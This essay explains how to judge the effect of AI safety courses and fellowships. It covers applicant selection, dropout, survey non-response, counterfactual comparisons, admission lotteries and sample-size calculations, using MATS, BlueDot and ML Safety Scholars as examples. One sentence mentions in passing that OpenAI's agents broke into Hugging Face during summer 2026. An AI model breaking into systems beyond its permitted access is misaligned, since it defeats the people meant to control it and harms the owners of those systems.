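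People who apply for a course on AI safety are probably more worried about AI, and more interested in working on it, than classmates who don't apply. This raises the level of worry measured at the end of the course and the number of graduates who later get jobs in the field. It can also shrink the measured change, because students who start near the top of a rating scale have little room to move up.

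Admitting the most committed applicants can raise a course's final figures but reduce the change it measures. Suppose one course admits people who on average give themselves a 70% chance of working in the field, and they finish at 75%. Another admits undecided people, who go from 20% to 40%. The first course has the higher final figure, but the change in the second was four times as large. If organisers instead pick open-minded people who haven't heard the arguments, the change could be larger than it would be among applicants in general. Without knowing how a programme chooses its students, a reader can't tell whether admission raised or lowered the measured change.

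Students who find the arguments weak have an extra reason to leave, so those who finish are usually more worried and more committed than the full group that started. A matched sample only partly solves this, since it leaves out any students who quit because the course didn't persuade them. Attrition usually raises the share of graduates with jobs in the field too, but a count of graduates' jobs also misses a student who leaves the course in week four because an AI safety organisation hired her.

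Some people who finish a course don't answer its follow-up survey. Pomona College in California reports in its *Alumni and Family Attitude Survey FAQ* that 19% of its current donors answered a survey, compared with 3% of people who had never donated. The college argues that the 419 non-donors who answered are enough for statistical confidence. That many responses keep random error small, but the results would still be biased if the 3% who answered like the college more than the 97% who didn't. Similarly, alumni who work in AI safety are probably more likely than other alumni to answer a survey from their old programme.

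Three alumni from the rounds covered by *MATS alumni impact analysis* said they were working on AI capabilities, meaning they were helping to make AI more powerful. Two of them first answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics, and MATS mentioned them in a correction. Two people aren't much evidence, but late answers can be a clue to what people who never answered would have said.

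The timing of a survey also affects who is counted. In BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course, 67% of participants attended session 8, according to Jones, and half submitted a project, so a survey handed out in that session could have reached more people than one attached to the project. The figures also leave out people whose answers organisers can't link across surveys, which happened to half of those who completed the final survey of the 2022 fellowships.

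### Do admission scores predict who gets involved?

If organisers can't tell which applicants will become committed, admission should distort the results less. The best-known test of whether they can tell comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and counts AI safety among its main causes. Its student group at Yale used to interview applicants for an introductory fellowship and admit about 15 of the highest scorers. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside compared the scores with how involved the fellows later became. They ranked involvement from running the group down to dropping out and never coming back.

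A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The results were:

| Round | People interviewed | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

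A commenter pointed out that with intervals this wide, the scores could still be strongly related to involvement. That is true of each round alone, but less so of the four combined. The four correlations average about −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.3, given roughly 15 fellows per round. A strong positive relationship among the fellows is therefore unlikely, though a modest one is possible.

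Another commenter raised a more serious objection, that interview scores might be useless for ranking the 15 people Yale admitted and still be good at separating them from the people it rejected. Height, for example, doesn't predict much about how good professional basketball players are, because nearly all of them are tall, but a team would be foolish to ignore it when choosing players. The Yale organisers replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the spring rounds. They also thought applicants had already filtered themselves by filling in a form, doing some reading and turning up to an interview. For their next round, they decided to accept everyone above a basic standard, up to 30 people.

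Organisers of a similar fellowship at the London School of Economics also found that overall application scores didn't predict involvement in the group, but interview scores predicted how well fellows contributed to discussions. The interview was itself a group discussion, so it tested applicants on almost exactly what the organisers judged them on later.

There is some evidence from AI safety too. According to an unsigned 2026 analysis of admissions at MATS, applicants who did well on a coding test were more likely to get in, but their scores had almost no relationship with the ratings their mentors gave them during the programme. The basketball objection applies here as well. In one part of the analysis, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the test and other information from the application together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three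 rounds of 55 to 67 fellows. The text gives the figure as less than 25%, which is wrong for two of the three rounds.

Selection may still be important, but much of it seems to happen when people decide whether to apply, before anyone scores an application. Organisers can strengthen this self-selection without rejecting anybody. One commenter on the Yale study proposed a very long application form that only the keenest people would finish, and another replied that most of those people would have become involved anyway.

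### ML Safety Scholars

Woodside later managed ML Safety Scholars, an online programme that the Center for AI Safety ran in summer 2022, and published a frank report on it. The students, mostly undergraduates, spent ten weeks learning machine learning and then studying AI safety. Over 450 people applied, and the programme admitted just over 100. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out.

All 63 graduates answered the final survey. It was anonymous, but to get their stipend, students had to confirm on a separate form, under their own names, that they had completed it. The stipend was $4,500 for those who did the final project and $4,000 for those who didn't. This incentive worked only on graduates, because people who dropped out had no final stipend to lose.

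Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said a less important one. The question was retrospective. Before the programme, two-thirds of the graduates had read a book on AI safety, and 90% had had some contact with AI safety or effective altruism.

Woodside reports that many graduates were trying to work in AI safety and that the programme had made them more confident in that choice. It reduced some students' desire to do safety research. He didn't think this was necessarily bad, because many had joined to find out whether the work suited them. First- and second-year students were more likely than others to say the programme made them think they were a good fit.

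He also wished he had included more counterarguments, and named some by Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers. This matters for the 44 to 1 result because students who mostly read one side of an argument tend to move towards it. It could also have affected who stayed, since a sceptic might have found the readings one-sided and left without saying so.

The 41 students who left gave these reasons, and some gave more than one:

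| Reason for leaving | Students |
|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 |
| Wanted to spend time on other things | 12 |
| Harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 |
| Plagiarism | 8 |
| Never submitted the first assignment or contacted staff | 4 |
| Work or school | 3 |
| Confused by staff's instructions | 2 |
| Unspecified | 6 |

No student is listed as having found the arguments unconvincing, but one who did might well have said that she wanted to spend time on other things. A student who gave that reason might also have left for another AI safety project, which would count as a success for the field.

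Women were much more likely to leave. Woodside doesn't give the counts, but his percentages for women fit a total of 30, and about 12 women graduated. That would mean that about 18 of 30 women dropped out (60%), compared with about 23 of the other 74 students (31%). He reports an odds ratio of 5.5, which doesn't mean that women were 5.5 times as likely to leave. The odds of leaving are the number who left divided by the number who stayed:

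(18 ÷ 12) ÷ (23 ÷ 51) ≈ 3.3

His figure is probably higher because his analysis also accounted for other factors, such as how much mathematics students had taken. The estimate is rough, partly because staff had to guess the gender of students who left. He gives an 80% interval of 2.6 to 12, and the more usual 95% interval would be about 1.7 to 18.

Women were more likely than men to leave for personal, family or health reasons (20% versus 9%), and staff caught a larger share of the women plagiarising (17% versus 5%). Many students had assumed the advertised workload of 30 to 40 hours a week was exaggerated. Woodside thought he should have followed up more with students who fell behind, especially women, and offered extensions more freely.

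An organiser's rules can also change who counts as a graduate. The programme originally required students to pass every assignment, but Woodside later let them skip two because about six students probably wouldn't have graduated in time otherwise. Without those six, there would have been 57 graduates, still with a 100% response rate, and the share who found AI safety more important could have been between 67% and 77%, depending on how those six had answered.

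### From 42% to 82%

The 44 graduates are 70% of the 63 who answered. To find out what the share could have been among everyone who started, we can try the two most extreme assumptions about the 41 who left. If none of them came to think AI safety more important, the share is:

44 ÷ 104 = 42%

If all of them did, it is:

(44 + 41) ÷ 104 = 82%

The true share must lie between these two figures if the graduates' answers are accurate. If five of the 44 answered only out of politeness to the people who had paid them, the lower figure falls to 38%. The upper figure is also slightly too high, because four of the students who left never handed in the first assignment, and the programme can hardly have changed their minds. Counting those four as unchanged lowers the upper figure to 78%.

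The range covers only the 104 people who started, not the roughly 350 applicants the programme turned down. A new group of students could give a different result by chance. The range also doesn't show whether the programme caused the change.

Neither extreme is likely. If students who left were half as likely as graduates to come to think AI safety is more important, about 14 of them did, and the overall share is 56%. Woodside asked dropouts for feedback and says it was fairly similar to the feedback overall, with many wanting a lower workload. This is mildly reassuring, though students who disliked the whole subject were probably less likely to reply.

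Even in the worst case, more students moved up than down. If all 41 students who left had decided that AI safety was less important, 44 would have moved up and 42 down. That lead is very small, but the assumption behind it is extremely pessimistic.

### Why weighting may not help

Survey researchers often try to correct for missing people by weighting answers. Women were about 29% of the students who started but only 19% of the graduates, so an analyst could give female graduates' answers enough extra weight to make up 29% of the total.

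Weighting by gender would make almost no difference here, because Woodside found no significant relationship between graduates' gender and whether they said the programme had made AI safety seem more important. For example, if eight of the 12 women and 36 of the other 51 graduates had said so, weighting would lower the result from 69.8% to 69.5%.

The weighted figure looks more precise than a range of 42% to 82% because it also assumes that women who left would have answered like women who stayed, and likewise for everyone else. This would be reasonable if they left because of illness or a family emergency. But if two women with the same background read the same article, and one was convinced and stayed while the other thought it was silly and left, weighting would wrongly replace the second woman's opinion with the first's.

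Weighting therefore narrows the range only if known traits explain why people's chances of leaving were related to their answers. Gender, year of study and mathematical background probably don't explain much of that. A student's opinion halfway through the course might, so it would be worth asking all students in week three how convincing they find the arguments. Woodside found no significant difference in the chance of leaving between students who had completed an earlier AI safety reading group and those who hadn't, but with only 104 students, he could have missed a moderate one.

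### Checking a published percentage

A reader can check most published percentages in four steps:

1. Find the total. This should be everyone who started or, as in BlueDot's study of its 2022 course, everyone who received an offer. If a page gives only a percentage, the reader has to ask the organisers for the numbers.
2. Count the losses. Subtract the people whose answers are in the figure from the total. The missing people include those who left, those who didn't answer and those whose answers couldn't be linked.
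3. Compute the extremes. Count all the missing people as "no", then count them all as "yes". The width of the range always equals the share of people missing, so if 40% are missing, the range is 40 percentage points wide.
4. Compare leavers with stayers at the start, using the first survey or the application forms. If the leavers started out less interested, the truth is probably nearer the lower end. If the two groups started out alike, that's a good sign, but they may still have reacted to the course differently.

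Here are the first three steps for four programmes:

| Figure | Total | Missing | Published | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, summer 2026: career goals shifted at least partly | 27 | 1 | 69% | 67–70% |
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022: AI safety seems more important | 104 | 41 | 70% | 42–82% |
| MATS, 2024 survey: working on AI alignment | about 157 | about 85 | 78% | 36–90% |
| AIS Collab Germany, two rounds: plan a long-term career in AI safety | 123 | about 97 | about 25% | 5–84% |

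ARENA and ML Safety Scholars both have figures of about 70%, but ARENA's is much more reliable because only one person dropped out. ARENA also selected its participants heavily, which the range doesn't show. The figure from AIS Collab Germany provides almost no information about the people who took its course.

According to Longterm Wiki, 72 alumni of the first four rounds of MATS answered, a response rate of 46%, so about 85 people are missing. The MATS figure is about jobs, so anyone with a list of names could narrow the range by looking those people up. The range for ML Safety Scholars is harder to narrow because it concerns what people thought in 2022, and asking them now would rely on their memory.

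The same method works for averages, but the ranges are often too wide to be useful. Suppose 20 people start a course and the 12 who answer at the end put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% on average. The average for the whole class could be anywhere from 18%, if the other eight would all have said 0%, to 58%, if they would all have said 100%.

Of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit, only two published a response rate for the survey behind their results. ML4Good says the audit prompted it to publish its own assessment, with a response rate and an attempt to estimate the results for alumni who didn't answer.

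Organisers can survey the students who leave instead of estimating their views. ML Safety Scholars could have offered each of its 41 leavers $50 to answer five questions, for a total of $2,050, less than half of one full stipend. An organiser with less money could pick ten leavers at random and try hard to reach all of them. If three of the ten said that AI safety now seemed more important, that would suggest about 12 of the 41, and an overall share of about 54%. Ten is a small sample, but random selection makes it more informative than answers from whichever ten leavers replied to a group email.

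## Estimating what would have happened without the course

Even if every student answers both surveys, the difference between their answers doesn't measure the effect of the course, because some students might have changed their minds or plans anyway.

### People and events move anyway

Most people who apply for a course on AI safety are already interested in it, and some are well on their way into the field. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, 80 of the 647 current and former fellows (12%) had done a different fellowship first. At MATS, the share was 15%. The true shares are probably higher, since people leave fellowships off their LinkedIn profiles. If someone takes a job in AI safety after her second fellowship, that fellowship may have helped, but she was already moving toward the field before it began.

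The world also changes in the meantime, as it did when OpenAI released ChatGPT between BlueDot Impact's two counts for its 2022 course.

Summer 2026 was a bad time to measure risk beliefs, because it was full of AI incidents and public warnings. A student who started an eight-week course in June would have been partway through it when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Suppose her class's average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 20% to 30% over the summer, while the average among similar people outside the class rose from 20% to 27%. The course would then account for about three of the ten points:

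(30 − 20) − (27 − 20) = 3

Some of those three points might come from the course and the news together. A student who has just read how companies try to contain their models may find the attack more alarming than her flatmate does. That is still an effect of the course, but it might be smaller in a year without such news.

### Asking participants, or reading their old plans

The easiest method is to ask participants what they would have done otherwise. MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme and let them give several answers. The most common was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), followed by a job at a technology company that doesn't work on alignment (21%), independent alignment research with a mentor (13%) and taking classes (13%). Since the answers can overlap, between 24% and 37% thought they might have done independent alignment research that winter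 anyway.

Participants' answers about what they would have done without the programme are useful, but they cover only one winter. Someone who would have spent that winter at a technology company might still have joined a safety team the following summer. People who have just enjoyed a programme may also give it too much credit, though a few may give it too little because they are proud of having succeeded on their own.

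BlueDot relied on applicants' earlier plans when it credited its 2022 course with bringing in most of the 20 newcomers who had shown no interest in an AI safety career. This assumes that, without the course, people would have roughly kept to those plans for two years.

BlueDot could have tested that assumption on the 108 applicants to whom it made no offer. Some of them presumably had no plans to work on AI safety either. If hardly any of those without plans had entered the field by 2024, the claim about the 20 would be much more convincing. If a good number had, some of the 20 would probably have entered the field without the course.

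### Asking people in the field what brought them there

A funder can also survey people who already do the work and ask how they came to it. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran large surveys of this kind in 2020 and 2023, covering work on several global risks, including AI and engineered pandemics.

For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whose careers its staff and advisers thought especially promising. It paid them $200 each for a survey that took about three hours, and 217 answered. The response rate was 90%, so missing answers can't have distorted the results much.

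The choice of whom to invite could have distorted the survey's results a lot more. Advisers recommended people they knew of, and some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Open Philanthropy also wanted people who were familiar enough with effective altruism, or close enough to someone in the community, not to find the questions strange. An engineer who had moved into AI safety without ever meeting anyone from that movement would probably not have been invited. She would also have been unlikely to credit the movement's student groups and conferences with her move, so the survey would tend to miss people who entered the field another way.

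The 2023 results are easier to interpret because respondents had to come up with their own answers. As Asya, in *the case for ai safety capacity building work*, describes, 329 people listed the four most important influences on their careers, and they could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. Some of the answers were:

| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
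| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 | 2% |

In total, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. Asya works on that team and wrote the post to encourage more people to do this kind of work. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025.

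The survey doesn't show that university groups are very effective, because it included only people who were already working in the field or seemed likely to. It left out everyone who joined a group and then went into another field, such as banking. 82 would be an impressive number if the groups had reached 1,000 people, but less so if they had reached 50,000, and many of the 82 might then have found AI safety anyway.

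Many AGI Safety Fundamentals students would have been too new to be in a survey in 2023, so the course's low figure doesn't show that it was ineffective, either. The first reading groups behind the course met in 2021. After the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy estimated that people often took two to four years to go from first hearing about effective altruism to being involved enough for an adviser to recommend them.

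Several programmes can also deserve credit for the same career. Asya gives the example of Adam, who expected from an early age that superintelligence would be scary, but thought nobody would build it in his lifetime. He joined the Harvard student group's reading group and met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at one of the group's retreats. He then applied to MATS, which led to his current job at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If he would never have applied to MATS without the reading group, and never have reached Redwood without MATS, then both programmes were necessary, but together they added only one person to the field.

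Surveys like these are good for finding influences that an organiser wouldn't think to study, such as a blog or a friend. They can't be used to work out what share of a course's students entered the field because of the course.

### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, whose participants work on research projects in small teams, commissioned Arb Research to assess its impact. This is the main outside attempt to estimate what such a programme achieves. One preliminary result was that the camp creates one new AI safety researcher per $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

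The camp deserves some credit for asking outsiders to check its results, which most programmes have never done. But the assessors were working for the programme, and the camp published this figure in an appeal for money that it said it needed to survive.

The cost per new researcher depends heavily on what would have happened without the camp. Someone who starts AI safety research after the camp may have attended because she had already decided to become a researcher. If half the new researchers would have started anyway, the cost of each additional one doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000. If nine in ten would have, it is between $120,000 and $300,000. Even that might be a reasonable price for a whole career, but a donor choosing between programmes would want to know which figure applies, and an assessor can't find out by studying only the people who attended.

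### Comparing students with rejected applicants

Rejected applicants could serve as a comparison group because they were exposed to the same news as the students, and organisers already have their names and can look up their jobs. Yet none of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group.

A simple comparison would flatter most courses, because organisers usually admit the stronger applicants and rejection may discourage the others.

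One solution is to compare only applicants who scored close to the admission cutoff. Suppose a course scores applications out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Two years later, 35% of those who scored 70–74 are working in the field, compared with 28% of those who scored 65–69, a gap of seven percentage points. If, on each side of the cutoff, the share working in the field rises by about three percentage points for every five points of score, stronger applications explain about three percentage points of the gap and the course explains about four.

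Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that nothing except admission changes suddenly at the line. The assumption fails if staff quietly raise a favourite applicant from 69 to 71, or if they ignore the scores in the final decision. The design also needs many applicants near the line, and it estimates the effect only on them. An applicant who scored 95 might gain much more or much less from the course.

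Some rejected applicants also join other programmes. *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants* sorts dozens of programmes by stage and type of work to help rejected applicants find another one. Ryan, one of the people in Asya's post, applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations, then joined the pilot of MATS, and now helps lead it. If either organisation had used its rejected applicants as a comparison group, he would have counted as a major success in that group.

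If most rejected applicants take a similar course elsewhere, comparing them with accepted applicants estimates how much better this course is than the alternatives. A funder deciding whether to pay for one more fellowship may want this estimate. But if ten equally good fellowships each ran the study, all ten might find no effect, even though closing all of them would keep many people out of the field. Organisers should therefore record which other programmes the rejected applicants attended.

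Course staff should also ask applicants for permission to check on their careers, since people applying for a place may not expect this two years later. In future rounds, the application form could ask for permission with a tick box.

### Delayed starts and lotteries

In a delayed start, organisers admit everyone but decide at random who begins now and who waits. The ISRCTN trial registry describes one such study of a social action programme in Newham, London. The researchers planned to randomly split about 300 pupils from 14 secondary schools into two groups, balanced by school year and gender, and compare the groups' wellbeing and connection to school.

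If an organiser randomly assigns applicants to start the course now or later, the two groups should be alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. This design would work well for risk beliefs, since the organiser could survey both groups when the first one finishes. The comparison assumes that waiting doesn't itself change people, although some might start the reading list early. The design's big weakness is that everyone eventually takes the course, so it can't show whether the course increases the number of people working in the field five years later.

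An admission lottery lets researchers estimate what would have happened without the course, because the people who lose the draw don't get a place later. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports that, in a randomised trial, summer programmes at an elite technical institution for high-school students increased the number of degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Selective institutions can therefore randomise admission and wait years for the result.

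No AI safety course or fellowship appears to have published a lottery, a delayed-start study or a study of people on either side of an admission line. (Alexander's experiment assigned people to essays by birth date, but reading an essay is a long way from taking a course.)

The closest study found tested a nine-week online course on advocacy, effective altruism and career planning, run by Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal advocacy. The organization randomly chose 161 of 321 applicants to invite and turned down the rest. It had registered its study plan in advance, which makes it much harder to swap a disappointing outcome for a better one later. Six months after people applied, it asked both groups about their attitudes, career plans and the steps they had taken.

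The invited group reported more changes to their career plans. Part of the difference was equivalent to an extra two in ten people making small changes to their long-term plans, or an extra one in ten making substantial ones. The course had no clear effect on attitudes, such as how people ranked different causes.

The uninvited applicants were less likely to complete both surveys, so the groups being compared were no longer random. We can't tell whether this made the course look more or less effective than it was. If applicants who lost interest after the apology skipped the second survey, the remaining comparison group would look too keen, and the course would look less effective. If those who skipped it were busy with new jobs, the opposite would be true. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data using different methods and found effects of a similar size, but none was statistically significant.

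Animal Advocacy Careers also looked people up on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied. It found the results promising, and the results didn't depend on who answered a survey. But it thought the check came too soon for most people to have acted on new plans, and judging a job from a profile is subjective. A commenter who had advised on the study suggested using a rater who didn't know which group each person was in, and paying people well to answer another survey.

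The charity kept people in the invited group even if they barely took the course. This was important because only 42 of the 161 completed all of it, and 41 didn't reach 10%. If the charity had compared only those 42 with the uninvited applicants, it would have been comparing unusually determined people with a group that also included less determined ones.

### How many people a study needs

A study of 321 people may sound large, but it could easily miss a worthwhile effect on careers. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists and a 5% chance of seeing one that doesn't. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

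7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

Here, a is the share of students who would enter the field without the course, b is the share who enter it with the course, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power and a 5% significance level.

BlueDot's 2022 course provides realistic numbers. If it was responsible for all 20 of the people who had shown no interest, then 103 of the 342 people with offers, or 30%, would have been working in the field anyway, instead of 36%. To detect that difference, a lottery would need:

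7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.64) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 960

That is 960 people with offers and another 960 without. The course may have had a larger effect, though. Suppose it was also responsible for 31 of the 85 people who had already wanted to work in AI safety. Then only 72 of the 342, or 21%, would have been in the field without it, and a much smaller study would do:

| In the field without the course | With the course | People needed in each group |
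|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36% | about 960 |
| 21% | 36% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |

The last row uses invented figures for an introductory fellowship, where few students would go straight into the field.

BlueDot's figures are shares of everyone with an offer, so they already account for people who never attended. An organiser who starts from the effect on people who attend needs a larger study. If the course raises the share by six points among those who attend, but only three-quarters of people with offers attend, the difference between the groups is 4.5 points, and the required sample size rises from 960 to about 1,700.

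BlueDot could have compared its 342 successful applicants with the other 108 without running a lottery. Assuming that about 30% of them entered the field overall, the smallest gap it could have detected reliably is:

2.8 × √[0.3 × 0.7 × (1/342 + 1/108)] ≈ 0.14

If 22% of the 108 had entered the field, compared with 36% of the 342, BlueDot would probably have detected the difference. If 30% of the 108 had, the difference would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Because the groups are uneven, these 450 people give only about as much statistical precision as 330 split equally. Even a 14-point gap could come partly from who was admitted rather than from the course.

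Detecting a change in beliefs takes far fewer students than detecting a change in how many get jobs in the field. A job count records only whether each student got a job, so it misses a student who becomes much more likely to enter the field but doesn't get one. A question that asks for a probability can pick up smaller changes. The first survey also reduces the number of students needed, because a student's first answer predicts much of her last one.

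For example, suppose students' estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 25 points, and an organiser wants to detect a difference of ten points between two groups. Using only the final survey, each group would need about 98 people:

2 × 7.85 × 25² ÷ 10² ≈ 98

If students' first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answers removes 64% of the chance variation in the last ones. This reduces the number of people needed in each group from 98 to about 35. A smaller effect would take more people. Even with this adjustment, each group would need about 86 people to detect a rise of 6.4 points, the size of the rise after Soares's talk at Harvard.

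The real numbers should be somewhat higher, because students in the same discussion group influence one another. If one persuasive facilitator convinces all eight people at her table, that is less informative than eight people changing their minds separately. A belief study also can't show whether the arguments or the teacher's skill changed people's minds, as a critic complained about Anders's 2011 study.

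### Objections to lotteries

Some organisers think they can't wait for a better estimate of their course's effect. If a course starts in January 2027 and its organisers follow students for 18 months, they won't have results on jobs until the second half of 2028. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, the harm from admitting a slightly worse group of students could outweigh the benefit of a better estimate.

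Short timelines are a serious argument against making a course much worse in order to study it, but a lottery doesn't have to do that. The organiser runs the same course with the same number of places, and the extra work is mostly drawing names at random and looking people up on LinkedIn. Short timelines also make it worse to spend several years on a programme that doesn't work. An organiser in a hurry could start with past rounds, since applicants rejected in 2024 have already had two years to find jobs.

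Fairness is a harder problem. An applicant who spent a weekend on her application may be angry to learn that she met the standard and lost a draw. Some would mind this more than a rejection on merit. On the other hand, staff can't rank similar applicants very accurately, as the Yale scores suggest, so the usual process already contains a good deal of luck that nobody mentions. If organisers explain the draw before people apply, it's arguably more honest. They could also give the losers a letter saying that they had qualified. (The letter might help them get a job, which would slightly reduce the measured effect of the course.)

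Organisers also don't want to turn away the strongest applicants. They can admit those people outright and hold the lottery only among applicants they find hard to rank, but then the study can't measure the course's effect on the strongest applicants. Some organisers think that two or three participants account for most of a programme's value. If those participants are among the people admitted outright, the study could find almost no effect even though the course did a great deal of good.

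The course may instead make more difference to mid-ranked applicants, because outstanding applicants are the most likely to enter the field without help. A lottery among mid-ranked applicants can't settle which group benefits more, but organisers can use its results to make a decision they face every year, whether to admit 60 people or 80.

Lotteries are more practical for introductory fellowships, where a facilitator can usually teach whoever turns up, than for MATS, where researchers volunteer as mentors and choose whom they work with. Many of these mentors would refuse a fellow picked at random.

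### A plan for a course of 60

A course with 60 places is too small to measure an effect on jobs. With 30 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 33 points. It can still learn something about beliefs by using a delayed start:

1. Admit 60 people in the usual way, and tell them when they apply that a draw will decide whether they start in September or January.
2. Give all 60 the first survey, then draw the 30 who start in September.
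3. Give all 60 the second survey when the September group finishes, and pay both groups the same amount to answer it. At $20 each, this costs $1,200.
4. Publish the average change in each group and the number of missing answers, with the extreme-case range if more than a few people are missing.

Under the same assumptions as before, this study would detect a difference of about 11 points. It might miss a smaller effect, so the organiser should publish the margin of error and not treat a null result as proof that the course failed. Repeating the study for two or three years would narrow the margin, and nobody would lose a place on the course.

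To measure the effect on jobs, the organiser should keep the application scores, ask applicants for permission to follow up, and use the same definitions as other courses so that their results can be pooled. Ten courses, each with 30 applicants just above the admission line and 30 just below it, would allow a comparison of 300 people with 300. That would be enough to detect a difference of about 10 or 11 percentage points if the groups were otherwise alike, though correcting for the scores would make the estimate less precise.

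### A plan for a course of several hundred

Suppose a course has 300 places and 900 applicants. Staff could offer 100 places to the people they most want, reject the 400 who don't seem ready, and fill the other 200 places by lottery from the remaining 400. They would then compare the 200 winners with the 200 losers, leaving out the first 100.

Before the draw, the organiser would publish a single main outcome, such as working at least half-time on AI safety 18 months later. Someone who doesn't know who won would then check that outcome for all 400 people. The analysis would group everyone by their result in the draw, including winners who drop out and losers who get into a later round. The organiser would also report how many losers got in later.

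One round could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points. If it found a five-point difference, the margin of error would be about nine points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of 14. Five rounds would put 1,000 people in each group, enough to detect the six-point difference in the BlueDot example. Looking up 2,000 people at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's time, which an organisation that has trained over 10,000 people could manage.
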